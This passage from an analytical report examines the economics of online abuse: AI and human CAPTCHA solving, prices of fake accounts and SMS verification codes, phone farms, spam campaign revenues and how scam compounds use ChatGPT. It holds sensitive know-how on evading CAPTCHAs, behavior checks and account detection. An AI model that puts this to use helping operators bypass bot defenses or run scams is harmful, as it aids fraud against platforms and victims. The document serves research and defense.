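| September 2026 | Self-run solver (Salman and Bicakci) | No fee per answer | 87.9% | 17.1 seconds |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the human services of 2010 mostly read distorted text, while the AI systems faced picture puzzles that also take people longer. Distorted text is now the easiest kind of puzzle for AI. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten puzzle types, and four read every distorted-text puzzle correctly.

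### Can sites still win by changing the puzzle?

In 2010 a site could make a software solver obsolete before it had paid for itself by changing its CAPTCHA. Whether that still works seems to depend on how big the change is.

Small changes to a CAPTCHA's pictures no longer stop solvers for long. A site can alter its pictures in ways that people hardly notice but that mislead a particular classifier. When Salman and Bicakci did this to the fast classifier in their own solver, its accuracy fell from 83% to zero. The solver's slower model could still identify most of the altered pictures, and the solver used those answers to retrain the fast classifier without human help, raising its accuracy on altered pictures to 65%. Salman and Bicakci then simulated a year in which the site devised new alterations every month. The fast classifier's accuracy dropped each time, in some months almost to zero,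 but averaged 60 to 64% after retraining.

Adding new objects to the puzzle also protects the site only briefly. The original classifier could not recognize taxis. After training on about as many taxi pictures as one puzzle supplies, it recognized 86% of them, and with two puzzles' worth it recognized 96%. Boats were harder because they vary more in appearance, and with the few examples available it never got past about 48%. Learning a new object also made the classifier somewhat worse at the old ones. Even so, the site gained little by adding taxis and boats, because the slower model could identify both from the start.

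Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each adjustment costs the attacker $100 in computing and attention, and the solver then gets 88% of puzzles right. Ignoring running costs, the solver would become as cheap as human labor at 50 cents per 1,000 correct answers after about 227,000 attempts. At ten attempts per second, that would take a little over six hours, compared with eleven weeks for the $10,000 solver in the 2010 calculation.

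Sites can block AI agents better by designing new kinds of puzzles. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that leading models solved two older types 80 to 100% of the time. They then created 27 new types around tasks that AI agents do badly, such as combining clues from a moving image or dragging pieces into place. The best model, GPT-5.2, solved 5.9% of these puzzles, while people solved 98.8%, taking 31 seconds on average.

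The GPT-5.2 test cost $3,122, or more than $100 for each puzzle it solved. Google's much cheaper Gemini 3 Flash solved 3.2% of the puzzles at roughly 40 cents per success, or about $400 per 1,000 solved. Paying for more reasoning helped only slightly. Gemini 3 Flash solved 0.6% with minimal reasoning and 3.2% at its highest setting, where it averaged 18,500 reasoning tokens.

These results probably make new puzzles look safer than they are. Liu and colleagues chose the 27 types partly because Gemini 3 Flash failed at least 70% of the trial puzzles, so similar models were likely to score low. None of the models had been trained on the new types, and training can help a great deal. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on 20 existing puzzle types and raised its success rate from 11% to about 71%, compared with 94% for people on the same puzzles.

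The 20 CAPTCHA types in *CaptchaArena* include all six that Wang and colleagues found hard. Four of the 20 account for about three-fifths of the trained model's remaining gap to people, so at least two of the six hard types are among the other 16, where the model was only about 12 points behind on average. The comparison is inexact because the puzzles were new, but it suggests that some types that looked safe in late 2025 were hard mainly because the models had never been trained on them.

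Training a model brings back a fixed cost, but a much more useful one than the old $10,000. One model covers all 20 CAPTCHA types, and once someone publishes it, others can use it without paying for the training.

Many sites also record mouse movements and timing, and reject a correct answer if the visitor does not seem to be human. In *HLL*, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 88% of puzzles from eight types when only the answer counted, but 24% when the site also checked its behavior. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score with behavior checks, at 45%. Four months later, *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reported success rates of up to 80% on puzzles with behavior checks, at an average of about 112 seconds per task. Part of that gain came from newer models.

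A new puzzle type or behavior check therefore still gives a site an advantage over AI, but judging by these results, that advantage may last months rather than years. The site also has to pay designers to invent new types, test them on real people and repeat this when models catch up, which costs much more than changing a font did.

### How much cheaper can answers get?

The price of human labor also limits what hard puzzles can achieve. An attacker whose AI fails can still send the puzzle to a human service, so the most any CAPTCHA can cost him is the price of a human answer. The puzzles that Liu and colleagues designed take people about 31 seconds. If workers charge in proportion to time, and ten-second puzzles cost $1 per 1,000, these would cost about $3.10 per 1,000. Replacing a ten-second puzzle with one that AI can almost never solve would therefore add about a fifth of a cent to the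 attacker's cost per account.

AI can lower the price below that, but there isn't much left to save. Salman and Bicakci give no cost per 1,000 for their solver, so this rough guess assumes that a suitable computer rents for $1 per hour. If it handles one puzzle at a time, at 17.1 seconds each, 1,000 puzzles cost $4.75, which is more than a cheap human service charges. But the solver spends only a fraction of that time analyzing pictures. Salman and Bicakci measured an average of 71 milliseconds per picture, so a grid of nine takes about 0.6 seconds. If the computer could work on enough puzzles at once to stay busy, the cost would be about 18 cents per 1,000.

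That is less than the 50 cents that workers earned in 2010, so a well-run AI service could undercut even the cheapest labor. For most attackers the saving would hardly matter. Someone opening 10,000 accounts would pay $1.80 for the answers instead of $10. In the spam example, the break-even point would fall from 100 messages to 18. A spammer whose accounts last for only 50 messages would then make a profit, but the change would make almost no difference to a scammer who hopes to take $1,000 from one victim.

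The evidence suggests that AI has done more to remove the defender's advantage in speed than to reduce the price. Human answers were already so cheap that even a free solver could save an attacker only about a tenth of a cent per puzzle. But attackers can now use software on puzzles that once required people, and can keep using it when the site makes small changes.

Using software instead of human solvers has practical benefits for attackers beyond the price per answer. They don't have to recruit workers, even to handle a sudden surge in demand. An AI agent filling in a sign-up form can also attempt the puzzle without an outside service. These benefits are probably worth more to a large operation than the saving on wages, although none of the studies estimates their value.

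It is harder to say whether AI has already lowered retail prices. The human price that Wang and colleagues use comes from earlier measurements, so it cannot show a recent fall. They report that commercial solving services have begun to combine AI with human workers. At current costs, it would make sense for software to take the easy puzzles and people to take those it gets wrong. If services divide the work this way, the prices of easy and hard puzzles should diverge. Services that use AI could also keep the savings as profit until competitors forced them to cut their prices.

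### What honest users pay

Attackers can pay other people to solve the CAPTCHAs that honest users have to solve themselves. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 puzzles of the kinds popular websites then used. Distorted text took about 9 to 15 seconds, and picture grids about 15 to 32.

*Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023) followed more than 3,600 people who met reCAPTCHA v2 while creating accounts or recovering passwords at a large university. It estimated that reCAPTCHA v2 had taken up 819 million hours of people's time worldwide since its launch, and concluded that it was very costly, provided no real security and should be retired. The claim about security goes too far if CAPTCHAs still make abuse slightly more expensive, but they cost honest users much more. At $15 an hour, the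 31 seconds that people spent on each puzzle in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* are worth about 13 cents, while an attacker can buy the answer for a fraction of a cent.

Some participants in the 2023 study of 1,400 people quit before finishing, even though they would have been paid for completing the task. More quit when the puzzles were part of creating an account than when solving puzzles was the whole task. The study's dropout rates cannot be applied directly to a real site, because customers have no payment to lose by leaving but may want the account more.

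A CAPTCHA can cost a site more in lost customers than it costs an attacker to get past, even if few people drop out. Suppose 10,000 honest people start to sign up, each new customer is worth $5 to the site, and 3% leave because of the CAPTCHA. The site loses $1,500. An attacker who opens 10,000 accounts there pays $10 to $20 for the answers. The CAPTCHA is still worth having if it discourages enough abuse to outweigh the lost customers.

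Harder puzzles make this worse. Sites need puzzles that are hard for AI, and many of these require good eyesight, a steady hand or close attention to movement. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs can place a heavier burden on people with disabilities. On a popular site, even a small failure rate affects many people. If a million honest users had one try each and did as well as the testers in these studies, about 12,000 would fail the puzzles in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* and about 59,000 would fail those in *CaptchaArena*.

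## Prices of fake accounts, clicks and followers

Besides a CAPTCHA answer, a fake account needs an email address, an IP address that the site has not blocked and, on most large sites today, a phone number. Each of these adds to the cost of the account.

### What went into a Twitter account

For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months, with Twitter's permission. Prices ranged from 1 to 20 cents per account, with a median of 4 cents, or $40 per 1,000. Merchants rarely raised their prices, and never by more than 3 cents. They filled 70% of orders within a day, usually from stock. The typical account was a month old when the researchers bought it, and one merchant's accounts were almost a year old. Merchants advertised age as an advantage, because sites require stronger evidence before closing an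 older account.

According to sign-up records that Twitter shared with the researchers, the merchants had registered 79% of the accounts from unique internet addresses, spread over 164 countries. The largest merchants had roughly 17,000 to 22,000 addresses available on a single day, probably through hacked computers.

The merchants had also confirmed 77% of the accounts by email. The confirmed accounts cost an average of $47 per 1,000, and those without a confirmed email cost $30. Email accounts sold for $5 or $6 per 1,000, so most of the $17 difference must have come from something else, such as the work of answering the confirmation message.

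CAPTCHAs were a limited obstacle for the merchants. Twitter asked for one only when several sign-ups came from the same internet address, and the merchants had solved one for only 35% of the accounts they sold. When Twitter did ask, they failed 92% of their attempts but kept trying. Thomas and colleagues could not explain why the merchants did worse than the CAPTCHA-solving software of the time.

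Two small sellers on Fiverr, a freelance site, did much better, with median CAPTCHA success rates of 67% and 100%, which suggests that people were solving the puzzles. *Dirty Jobs* documented the same kind of freelance trade on Freelancer.com. But by the end of the study Twitter had closed 57% of the accounts from Fiverr sellers, compared with 5% of those from merchants who ran their own websites and had far more internet addresses. Having many addresses apparently helped more than skill at CAPTCHAs in keeping accounts open.

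The researchers then built software that recognized the merchants' sign-up patterns, and Twitter used it to close an estimated 95% of the accounts these merchants had registered, including unsold stock. Of 14,067 accounts the researchers bought immediately afterward, 90% were already closed when delivered. Two weeks later the figure had fallen to 54%, because the merchants had begun to register new accounts.

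Advertised prices hardly moved, but the price of a working account rose. With nine in ten accounts dead, an advertised price of $40 per 1,000 meant that 1,000 working accounts cost $400. Two weeks later they cost about $87, still more than double the original price. Merchants who replaced dead accounts for free would have absorbed some of this cost. Advertised prices can stay flat while a countermeasure is hurting the trade, which is a reason to treat every price series in this market with caution.

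The 27 merchants took in little money from selling Twitter accounts. Thomas and colleagues estimate that in one year the merchants' combined revenue from these sales was $127,000 to $459,000, and that they registered 10 to 20% of all the accounts that Twitter later closed for spam.

### The price of a phone number

In 2013, Twitter did not require a phone number, but sellers already offered Facebook accounts both with and without phone verification. Accounts without it cost about 10 cents, and phone-verified accounts cost 45 cents to $1.50. Sellers of SMS verification charged 10 to 15 cents per code in bulk and 25 cents per code for smaller orders. The researchers had permission to test only Twitter accounts, so the other offers went untested and some may have been scams.

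Much better price data now exist. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) studies the SMS verification market using the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, a public website that tracks the daily price of verification codes for more than 500 online platforms in almost every country. According to the index's *Methodology*, the team found 17 sellers, ranked them by web traffic and chose several of the largest that publish their prices and stock. Software collects the figures, and each average gives more weight to offers with more codes in stock.

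These are asking prices, and the weights depend on what sellers have left to sell, which may differ from what customers buy. An overpriced code that nobody wants still counts. The differences between countries are so large, however, that this is unlikely to explain them. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these averages for the year to July 2025:

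| Country of the phone number | Average price of one SMS verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. This fits sellers' costs, which are mainly for the SIM card and the equipment that holds it. Software can receive a text message and forward the code, so hardly any of the price pays for labor, and AI makes neither the card nor the equipment cheaper. But a comparison between countries cannot fully separate the effect of SIM costs from that of ID rules, or rule out other differences such as local demand.

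Most buyers can avoid countries where phone numbers are expensive. A Facebook account opened with a Russian number can post about American politics, and few readers will notice. But WhatsApp and Telegram show the user's phone number, so an account meant to look local needs a local number. Verification codes average $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram, compared with $0.10 for X and Instagram and $0.11 for TikTok. Over the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram, and they suspect that influence campaigns were buying local numbers. If so, sellers could not add enough local numbers within a month to keep prices steady, which is consistent with a limited supply.

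Cheap verification codes often fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify US Facebook accounts, codes from one large seller worked 21% of the time, and codes from another worked over 90% of the time. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number. Virtual numbers, which businesses rent in bulk over the internet, carry labels that many sites use to block them. Numbers on physical SIM cards from ordinary phone companies are much harder to tell apart from those of real customers. If a seller charged 26 cents per code whether or not it worked, a verified account would cost $1.24 at a 21% success rate and 29 cents at 90%.

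Some people pay nothing. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) examined disposable phone numbers, which let people receive codes without giving their own number. It found that messages tied to fake accounts had grown from thousands a year in 2018 to millions, and that large services such as Google and Facebook still sent codes to these numbers.

Sellers also spread the cost of a SIM card over many accounts. According to Anton Dek, who co-led the Cambridge study, sellers can use one card on hundreds of platforms, recovering its price on popular apps and profiting from the rest. A single platform may also accept the same number several times. *Identity Amortization* (2026) uses older data on Google accounts, from when bulk SIM cards cost 14 to 42 cents each and 58% of abusive accounts shared a number with at least four others. With five accounts per card, the phone number cost 3 to 8 cents per account,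 compared with 14 cents for a purchased code, which was good for only one account. A site can therefore raise the attacker's costs by limiting how often it accepts a number, even if SIM card prices stay the same.

### Bans and closures since 2025

If phone numbers are the scarce input, taking SIM cards away from sellers should raise prices. Several governments and sellers have recently tested something close to this, but there is little evidence so far.

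Russia banned people from registering accounts on behalf of others, and sellers stopped offering Russian codes in September 2025. They kept selling codes from other countries, some of them from offices in Russia. At the preceding year's average prices, a buyer who did not care about the country could switch from Russian codes at 8 cents to British ones at 10 cents.

Accounts on VKontakte, a Russian social network, did become much more expensive. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, a report from a NATO-accredited research center in Riga, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) found them selling for about 72 euro cents in late 2025, after the largest increase of any platform they followed. The law may not be the cause, because the lowest price of an SMS code for VKontakte fell over the same period. Better detection could explain the increase just as well. The network removed 96%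 of the fake accounts that the researchers identified there, a higher share than any other platform.

The United Kingdom's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on April 29, 2026, makes it an offense to own or supply a SIM farm without a legitimate reason. *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks* (Jackson, 2026) describes SIM farms as devices that can use five or more SIM cards, and reports that the ban was in force by early November. That month, police announced eight arrests and the recovery of more than a million stolen card details in a SIM-farm case. *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (Baldock, 2026) quotes a National Crime Agency official as saying that the farms let criminals "create huge numbers of fake online accounts."

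The ban is about a month old, too recent for a clear effect on prices to show. The UK committee that reviews the evidence behind new regulations rated the government's plans for evaluating the ban and three other measures as very weak (RPC, 2025). The Cambridge index could show the effect, because it records British prices every day. Its prices for WhatsApp and Telegram accounts with British numbers will be the most informative, because buyers can use foreign numbers for Facebook or TikTok accounts if British prices rise.

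One large seller, SMS-Activate, closed without notice in late December 2025. Twoline's *What Happened to SMS-Activate?* (2026) attributes the closure to some mix of payment, supply and regulatory trouble, but it is a vendor's blog post, which makes it a weak source, and it gives no prices from before and after. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues use Cambridge data to show that the lowest prices of verification codes for YouTube, Facebook and Instagram rose between 2024 and 2025, before both the closure and the British ban.

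### The bill for one account

Suppose an operator buys the CAPTCHA solution, email address and phone code needed to open an account on a site.

| Item | Cost per account |
|---|---|
| CAPTCHA answer | 0.1 to 0.3 cents |
| Email address (2013 price) | 0.5 to 0.6 cents |
| Phone code (average UK and US prices) | 10 to 26 cents |

The CAPTCHA makes up roughly 0.4 to 3% of the combined cost of the CAPTCHA and the phone code. For 10,000 accounts, free CAPTCHA solving would save $10 to $30 out of at least $1,000. Including the cost of internet addresses would lower the CAPTCHA's share further, but that cost per account depends on how many accounts the operator risks opening from each address.

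The CAPTCHA makes up a larger share of the combined cost when the phone number is cheaper. If five accounts share a SIM card at the older prices in *Identity Amortization*, that share is between 1 and 10%. It may be larger still for the cheapest accounts. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found Instagram accounts for less than one euro cent, far below the 10 cents that Instagram verification codes cost on average. Sellers at that price must be using very cheap numbers, reusing them or avoiding the phone check. A CAPTCHA answer bought for a tenth or a fifth of a cent would then be between a tenth and a quarter of the account's price.

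The same researchers tried to register accounts automatically on several platforms, which makes it possible to compare each site's defenses with the price of its accounts:

| Platform | Price of a fake account, late 2025 (euro cents) | Result of automatic sign-up |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 0.8 | Worked, usually with a CAPTCHA |
| X | 1.3 | Worked, usually with a CAPTCHA |
| YouTube | 6.7 | Worked without a CAPTCHA |
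| TikTok | 7.2 | Worked without a CAPTCHA |
| Facebook | 8.6 | Site suspended the accounts at once |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | Site suspended the accounts at once |

The two platforms that relied on CAPTCHAs had the cheapest accounts, and the two that spotted and suspended the new accounts had the most expensive. Six platforms are too few to prove that these defenses caused the price differences, and demand and account quality also affect prices. Still, there is little sign here that CAPTCHAs make accounts expensive.

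Better CAPTCHA solving can speed up registration. In 2013, about 8% of the merchants' attempts succeeded when Twitter asked for a CAPTCHA. A solver as accurate as Salman and Bicakci's, at 88%, would have produced eleven times as many accounts from the same attempts. Merchants would also have needed fewer fresh internet addresses, which they used mainly to avoid the CAPTCHA. A site could respond by limiting the number of accounts per address, even for visitors who solve the CAPTCHA.

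A CAPTCHA solver can't supply the phone numbers that some sites require to open an account. If an operator has 1,000 usable numbers and a site allows five accounts per number, the operator can open at most 5,000 accounts there, however cheap or accurate the solver is. Cheaper solving should therefore have little effect on the supply of accounts on sites that check numbers strictly. It matters most on sites that require only a CAPTCHA.

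### Likes, views and clicks

Most buyers of fake accounts want the activity the accounts can produce, and many buy that activity directly. The oldest way to produce it is to pay a crowd of people. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) studied a site where clients pay many people for small online tasks. One client obtained 2,290 YouTube accounts for about $252, or 11 cents each, and refused to pay for any account that YouTube asked to verify by phone. Another client ordered 2,190 accounts on a different site.

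These clients were paying partly for variety. Methods for detecting fake accounts typically look for signs that one person made them all, but thousands of different people made these, presumably on their own devices and connections. Some clients lost this advantage by telling all their workers to use the same password. An AI agent can fill in the same form for very little money, but its accounts will look alike unless its operator also pays for separate devices and internet addresses.

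Views and likes are now cheap. In the 2022/2023 round of the NATO center's experiment, which the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index cites, €10 bought 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. By late 2025, €10 bought 156,000 views on X.

Comparing these prices with wages shows which services could still involve human labor. In 2010, ten seconds of a CAPTCHA worker's labor cost 0.05 to 0.075 cents. At that rate, and treating euros and dollars as equal, the price of one view paid for about two seconds of labor in 2022 and about one second in 2025, even if the seller kept nothing. Nobody could profitably hire people to produce views at those prices, so software must already have been producing them. The price of a like pays for 13 to 20 seconds, enough for a person to click, and the 5-cent price of a comment pays for more than ten minutes.

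Comments are therefore the product most likely to get cheaper when AI does the writing. In their 2025 experiment, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues paid €121 for comments on their own advertisements and received 17,442, or 0.7 cents each, about a seventh of the earlier price. The drop fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. Sellers delivered more than three times the number ordered on Instagram and almost none on Facebook or TikTok, and comments on ads may differ from those in the earlier round. Sellers can also produce comments cheaply without AI by posting the same few phrases thousands of times.

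Platforms have been getting better at removing the fake accounts used for purchased engagement. Five weeks after the 2025 purchases, an average of 50% of these accounts were gone, up from 13% a year earlier. The share ranged from 4% on TikTok to 82% on X and 96% on VKontakte. On VKontakte, however, much of the engagement stayed up after the accounts behind it had disappeared.

Selling fake accounts, clicks and followers remains a small business by the standards of fraud. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues traced cryptocurrency payments and estimated that one Russia-based seller took in about $265,000 over two years, and a British one about $124,000. These estimates cover only payments that the investigators could link to the sellers.

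Clicks on advertisements earn more than views because an advertiser pays for each one, and AI has begun to do the click worker's job. Krebs on Security (2026) reports on an operation that the security company Bitsight found running on TV streaming devices. The devices pose as mobile phones, open AI-generated websites, and click on the ads there. Three vision and reasoning systems together find the ad on the page and move around the site as a person would. The operation still needs real devices on home internet connections, which it gets from the people who own the TV boxes.

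### Phone farms and the work of keeping accounts active

Accounts with no history are easy to spot, so operators "warm them up" by posting, scrolling and following others for weeks before using them. This takes far more labor than opening the account. Suppose a worker spends five minutes a day on an account for 30 days. At 25 cents an hour, about the top rate for CAPTCHA workers in 2010, that costs 63 cents. If the phone code, email address and CAPTCHA cost 11 to 27 cents, labor makes up roughly 70 to 85% of the total.

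Older accounts are expensive. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) looked at about 38,000 accounts listed for sale and found a median asking price of $298 on Instagram and $755 on TikTok. Many had a large following, and 30% dated from before 2020. AI can't make an account age faster, so it will not bring all of these prices down, but it could undercut accounts valued mainly for a few weeks of plausible activity.

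The usual equipment for this work is a phone farm, a rack of phones or bare phone circuit boards that one person controls from a computer. Because each account runs on a real device, its activity is harder to tell from a customer's. HUMAN Security, a company that sells bot detection, bought a phone farm, took it apart and priced everything else a beginner would need to run romance scams and similar schemes. Elizen, Santos and Sell's *FunFoneFarm and the Off-the-Shelf Scam Economy* sets out two budgets, one for buying the phones and one for renting virtual phones online.

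| Item | 20 phones, bought | 25 virtual phones, rented |
|---|---|---|
| Phones | $1,000 once | $1,200 a month |
| Internet addresses | $50 a month | $80 a month |
| Numbers for opening accounts | $100 a month | $50 a month |
| Control software | None listed | $20 a month |
| AI for images and text | $4,000 once | $40 a month |
| Automated contact with targets | None listed | $600 a month |
| Human chat workers | $250 a month | $480 a month |
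| Other AI fees | None listed | $500 a month |
| HUMAN's stated total | $5,000 once, then $450 a month | $2,970 a month |

This estimate comes from a vendor that benefits if fraud looks cheap and easy. The monthly items in the first budget add up to $400, not $450. Neither budget includes the operator's own time, a fake investment site or the launderers' fees. Elizen and colleagues compare the costs with $27.8 billion in yearly losses to romance and investment scams, but PPC Land points out that they name no outside source for that figure. Even a well-sourced worldwide total would not show what one farm with 20 phones could earn.

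The $450 a month also excludes the $5,000 the operator pays at the start. Spread over a year, that adds $417 a month, bringing the total to $867. Human chat workers account for 29% of that total and 16% of the cost of the rented version, so replacing them could save at most those shares. In the rented version, the two AI items already cost $540 a month, more than the chat workers.

In *When Fraud Becomes a Subscription*, Santos (2026) argues that chat workers "become optional" and that the cheapest operations may eventually need very few people. HUMAN's own budgets still include chat workers, but at scam-compound wages, $250 a month for a 20-phone operation isn't enough to hire even one full-time. An operation this size presumably uses AI for most of the chat, with a person taking over when a target looks promising. Elizen and colleagues describe chatbots that hold the early conversations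 and weed out people who are unlikely to pay.

Operators control the phones with scripts that tap, swipe and type. Writing a script that could reliably use a web browser used to take skill. On the farms that HUMAN examined, an AI assistant now writes and tests the scripts from a plain description, though it does not run the farm by itself.

AI also saves labor in writing posts and replies, and some of the evidence comes from sources other than companies selling protection. The University of Cambridge cites a study that found 1,140 accounts on X using generative AI to hold automated conversations. Accounts that vary what they write should survive longer, which may save operators more money than lower wages do. If half of an operator's accounts survive long enough to be useful, each useful account costs twice as much as a new one. Raising the survival rate to 80% would cut that cost by more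 than a third, even if phone numbers stayed at the same price.

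## Records and interviews from inside spam and scam operations

Researchers have seen inside both spam and romance-baiting operations. Software took over the sending of bulk email decades ago, so records from the spam trade show what limits a fraud after most of its labor is automated. Romance-baiting still employs buildings full of people, and interviews with scam workers show what AI has changed there.

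### What a spam campaign earned

Spammers rarely talk about their finances, and the conversion rate is the hardest figure to estimate from outside. To measure it for *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one operator's control) that was sending spam. Some of Storm's computers sent the emails, and others relayed orders to them from the operator's servers. The researchers ran eight relays of their own and replaced the spammer's web links in the orders passing through them with links to sites they had built. This didn't change the amount of spam recipients got, but anyone who clicked on an advertisement for an online pharmacy landed on a harmless copy of it. The copy showed an error message at checkout, so the researchers could count attempted purchases but not completed ones.

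The table follows the pharmacy emails over 26 days in March and April 2008.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Emails addressed | 347.6 million | – |
| Emails accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 | 0.013% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.27% |

The 28 shopping carts were worth $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million emails. Kanich and colleagues assume that the pharmacy kept about half, which leaves the spammer $3.93. The going rate for hiring someone to send spam was just under $80 per million, about 20 times as much, so a spammer who paid that would have lost money.

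Storm kept sending the emails anyway. Kanich and colleagues suggest that its owners were advertising the pharmacy for their own profit and didn't have to pay anyone for delivery. Their main expense would then have been building and maintaining the botnet, which the researchers guess cost about as much as two or three good programmers.

That guess gives a rough idea of labor's share of revenue. The researchers' relays handled about 1.5% of Storm, so the whole pharmacy campaign might have brought in $3.5 million a year, or $1.75 million after the pharmacy took its half. Three programmers at an assumed $50,000 each would have cost about 9% of the $1.75 million. Sending another million emails required no extra programming, so replacing the programmers with AI would have saved some money without making additional spam cheaper to send.

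Delivery mattered much more than wages. Mail servers never accepted three-quarters of the emails, because the address was invalid or the server blocked the sender. Filters then caught nearly all the rest at the big providers. In the researchers' test accounts, about one pharmacy email in 14,600 reached a Gmail inbox, one in 58,000 reached a Yahoo inbox, and none reached a Hotmail inbox. A spammer who doubled the share of emails that reached inboxes would probably have doubled his sales at almost no extra cost.

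LLMs might help with that, since they can word every email differently. But Storm was already doing a crude version of this in 2008, filling in templates so that no two emails were identical. Better wording also doesn't get around blocks on the sending computer. Of the 40,864 Storm computers that reported back on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a widely used blacklist. Most of these were on it before the researchers saw them receive any orders to send spam, and half of the others were added within an hour and a half.

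The conversion rate is uncertain because it is based on only 28 purchases. The true average for such a campaign could be anywhere from about 19 to 40 purchases, and the researchers warn strongly against applying their rates to other kinds of spam. Still, this uncertainty is too small to close the gap between $3.93 and $80.

### Who took the customers' money

People who buy from spam emails usually pay by card, so the shop needs an account at a bank willing to accept card payments on its behalf. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced everything a spammer needs between the email and the delivery of the goods. They collected nearly a billion spam links over three months, worked out which businesses ran the shops, and placed more than 100 orders for drugs, replica watches, herbal products and software to see where the money went.

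Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the goods, weighted by how much spam advertised them. One bank in Azerbaijan accounted for over 60%. The researchers did not buy from every site, so they assumed that shops belonging to the same business used the same bank. Their repeat orders largely confirmed this.

A heavily used supplier is a bottleneck only if it is hard to replace. A single Russian company had registered almost 40% of the web addresses in the spam, but spammers could choose from roughly 900 others, and an address cost less than $1 in bulk. Hacked computers that could host a shop cost between half a cent and 20 cents each. A new bank account for card payments was much harder to get. Levchenko and colleagues found no provider that would open one in less than five days, and the providers withheld part of the takings in case of trouble. When the researchers placed more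 orders over the next four months, many shops had changed banks, but nearly all had moved to another bank already on the list, and only one new bank appeared.

Leaked accounts from the same trade show how much each supplier earned. The owners of rival pharmacy businesses in Russia had fallen out, and hackers on each side released the other's records. In *PharmaLeaks* (2012), McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues used these records to study three businesses, GlavMed, SpamIt and RX-Promotion, with combined sales of more than $185 million. They had good reason to think the records were genuine, because the files contained every test order they had placed with the three businesses in earlier studies.

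Each business ran the shops and paid independent advertisers, called affiliates, a commission on every sale they brought in. Some affiliates sent spam, and others manipulated search results. RX-Promotion's own balance sheet lists $7.8 million in customer payments over seven months of 2010.

| Where the money went | Share of revenue |
|---|---|
| Commissions to affiliates | 38.1% |
| Drugs and shipping | 17.6% |
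| Payment processing | 13.2% |
| Web addresses, servers and other computing | 2.6% |
| Administration, mostly salaries | 2.5% |
| Customer service | 1.6% |
| Marketing, lobbying, fines and other costs | 8.0% |
| Profit | 16.3% |

Administration and customer service took 4.1% of revenue. If software had done all of that work for free, profit would have risen from 16.3% to 20.4% of revenue. Payment problems had a bigger effect. RX-Promotion's profit was over 30% in its best month, but when it lost the ability to process payments for controlled drugs, its sales fell, it paid large fines, and it made a loss in at least one month.

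GlavMed and SpamIt dealt with 21 payment companies, but three handled 84% of the revenue and almost half never processed a significant amount. Payment companies commonly withheld 10% of the takings for up to 180 days, and the owners planned knowing they might never receive it.

The 4.1% understates the labor share, because the commissions also paid for the affiliates' work. The records don't show how affiliates spent their income, but they suggest that the business was not short of workers. GlavMed accepted almost anyone as an affiliate and had more than 1,000 active ones, half of whom earned less than $292 a year. Across the three businesses, the top tenth of affiliates brought in 75 to 90% of the revenue, and five people each made more than $1 million within twelve months. AI could help more beginners write advertisements, but the business already had many beginners, and they sold very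 little.

By 2010, a spammer could reach another million addresses for almost nothing. His income depended on how many emails got past the filters and on whether the shop could find a bank. Modern scam centers may face a similar limit. Amerhauser and Goodwin found surprisingly little conflict between rival scam groups, except over payment channels and money laundering. If victims were scarce, the groups would have more reason to fight over them.

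### How a scam compound divides its work

The best evidence on staffing comes from Gressel and colleagues' interviews with 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Thirty of the insiders held more senior roles, such as team leader, compound manager or AI specialist. The researchers found participants through charities, survivor networks and earlier field contacts. They took notes instead of recording the interviews to protect participants.

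The researchers reconstructed almost the whole organization of one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. Trafficking victims sketched the floor plans, and people who had worked in the division's personnel department confirmed the numbers. About 260 of the staff, or 87%, were chat workers. The other 40 or so ran the division, maintained the technology, laundered the money and persuaded scam victims to make the large investments.

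The chat workers followed scripts. One former worker described copying and pasting set dialogues and being trained at length in how to give a target "emotional value." Another posed as a successful woman in the beauty industry, a profession the team had picked because most men wouldn't ask about the details.

This arrangement suits automation well because the scripts are already written, new workers need no experience, and a manager takes over once the target trusts the scammer, whether a person or a model wrote the earlier messages. But this is how one division was staffed. The work would be harder to divide this way in a scam run from a rented apartment, where the same three people do everything.

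From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 people they interviewed after that said workers used ChatGPT every day. Managers had told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of surveillance by the Chinese government. Workers used ChatGPT mainly to polish drafts, translate, and suggest replies to conversations they pasted in. They then copied the answers back into the chat by hand.

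Translation has probably changed the business most, because it let workers write fluently to people in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. In the earlier invented example, ChatGPT lets a worker who costs $2 per conversation write to people who previously required a bilingual worker at $6.

Fewer than 35% of the 34 participants described more ambitious trials, in which a model wrote many variations of the opening message or drafted replies to several victims at once so that one worker could manage more of them. None described a model that built trust with a victim from start to finish or ran an entire scam.

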